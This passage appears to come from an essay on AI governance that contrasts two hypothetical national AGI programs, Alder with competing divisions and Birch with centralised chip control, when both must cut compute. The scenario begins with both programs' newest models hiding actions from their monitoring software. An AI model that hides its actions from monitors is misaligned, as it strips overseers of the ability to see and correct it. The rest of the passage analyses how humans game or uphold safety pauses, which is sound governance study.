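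The founding law is the easiest feature to check because anyone can read it. The most telling details are whether it names a rival or a deadline, and whether a pause ends automatically or only after someone has shown that continuing is safe.

### One order in two programs

Two hypothetical programs, Alder and Birch, start with the same staff and chips and advance at the same speed. Alder keeps three former laboratories as competing divisions. Each controls its own chips, and the one with the strongest model gets more the following year. Alder's founding law requires it to reach AGI before China. Birch has one frontier builder, while the other two former laboratories review its work and do safety research. A single office holds all the chips and approves every large run. Birch's law requires a safety case and the votes of two-thirds of an expert board.

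In January, both programs find that their newest models have been hiding actions from the monitoring software. Both heads order a one-year cut in the compute used to improve each frontier system, to a fifth of its present level. By Gan's square-root rule, this should slow improvement to about 45% of its present speed.

Alder's three divisions all agree, and each reports its own figures. One says it needs a stronger model to study the deception properly, so it counts most of its next training run as safety research. The second hears about this and does the same. The third obeys, falls behind, and begins to worry about next year's chips. In May it reports the other two, so the rivalry does at least expose the evasion. But Alder's head has no engineers of her own to judge which runs are really safety research. By then the two divisions are using 70% of their old compute but still moving at about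 84% of their old speed.

At Birch, the office takes back four-fifths of the builder's chips on the first day. When the builder asks to train a stronger model for safety research, the office refuses after the reviewers say they can study the deception in the existing model. In April one reviewer raises a false alarm that delays the builder by three weeks. Several of the builder's best researchers resign over the summer because they have too little to do. Frontier capabilities advance at about 45% of their old speed, as the head intended.

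In October, the intelligence agencies report that China has almost caught up, and the president tells both programs to hurry. Alder has little speed to regain, and its two leading divisions just stop calling their work safety research. Birch could move much faster. If its office gave the builder all the compute that the three laboratories once used for capability research, the frontier would advance about 1.7 times as fast as in January.

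The president can replace the head of Birch's approval office in an afternoon. The new head signs the application for a very large run and sends it to the board, but the builder still can't explain why its last model hid its actions. Four of the nine members vote no, so the president has to ask Congress to change the law before the run can start.
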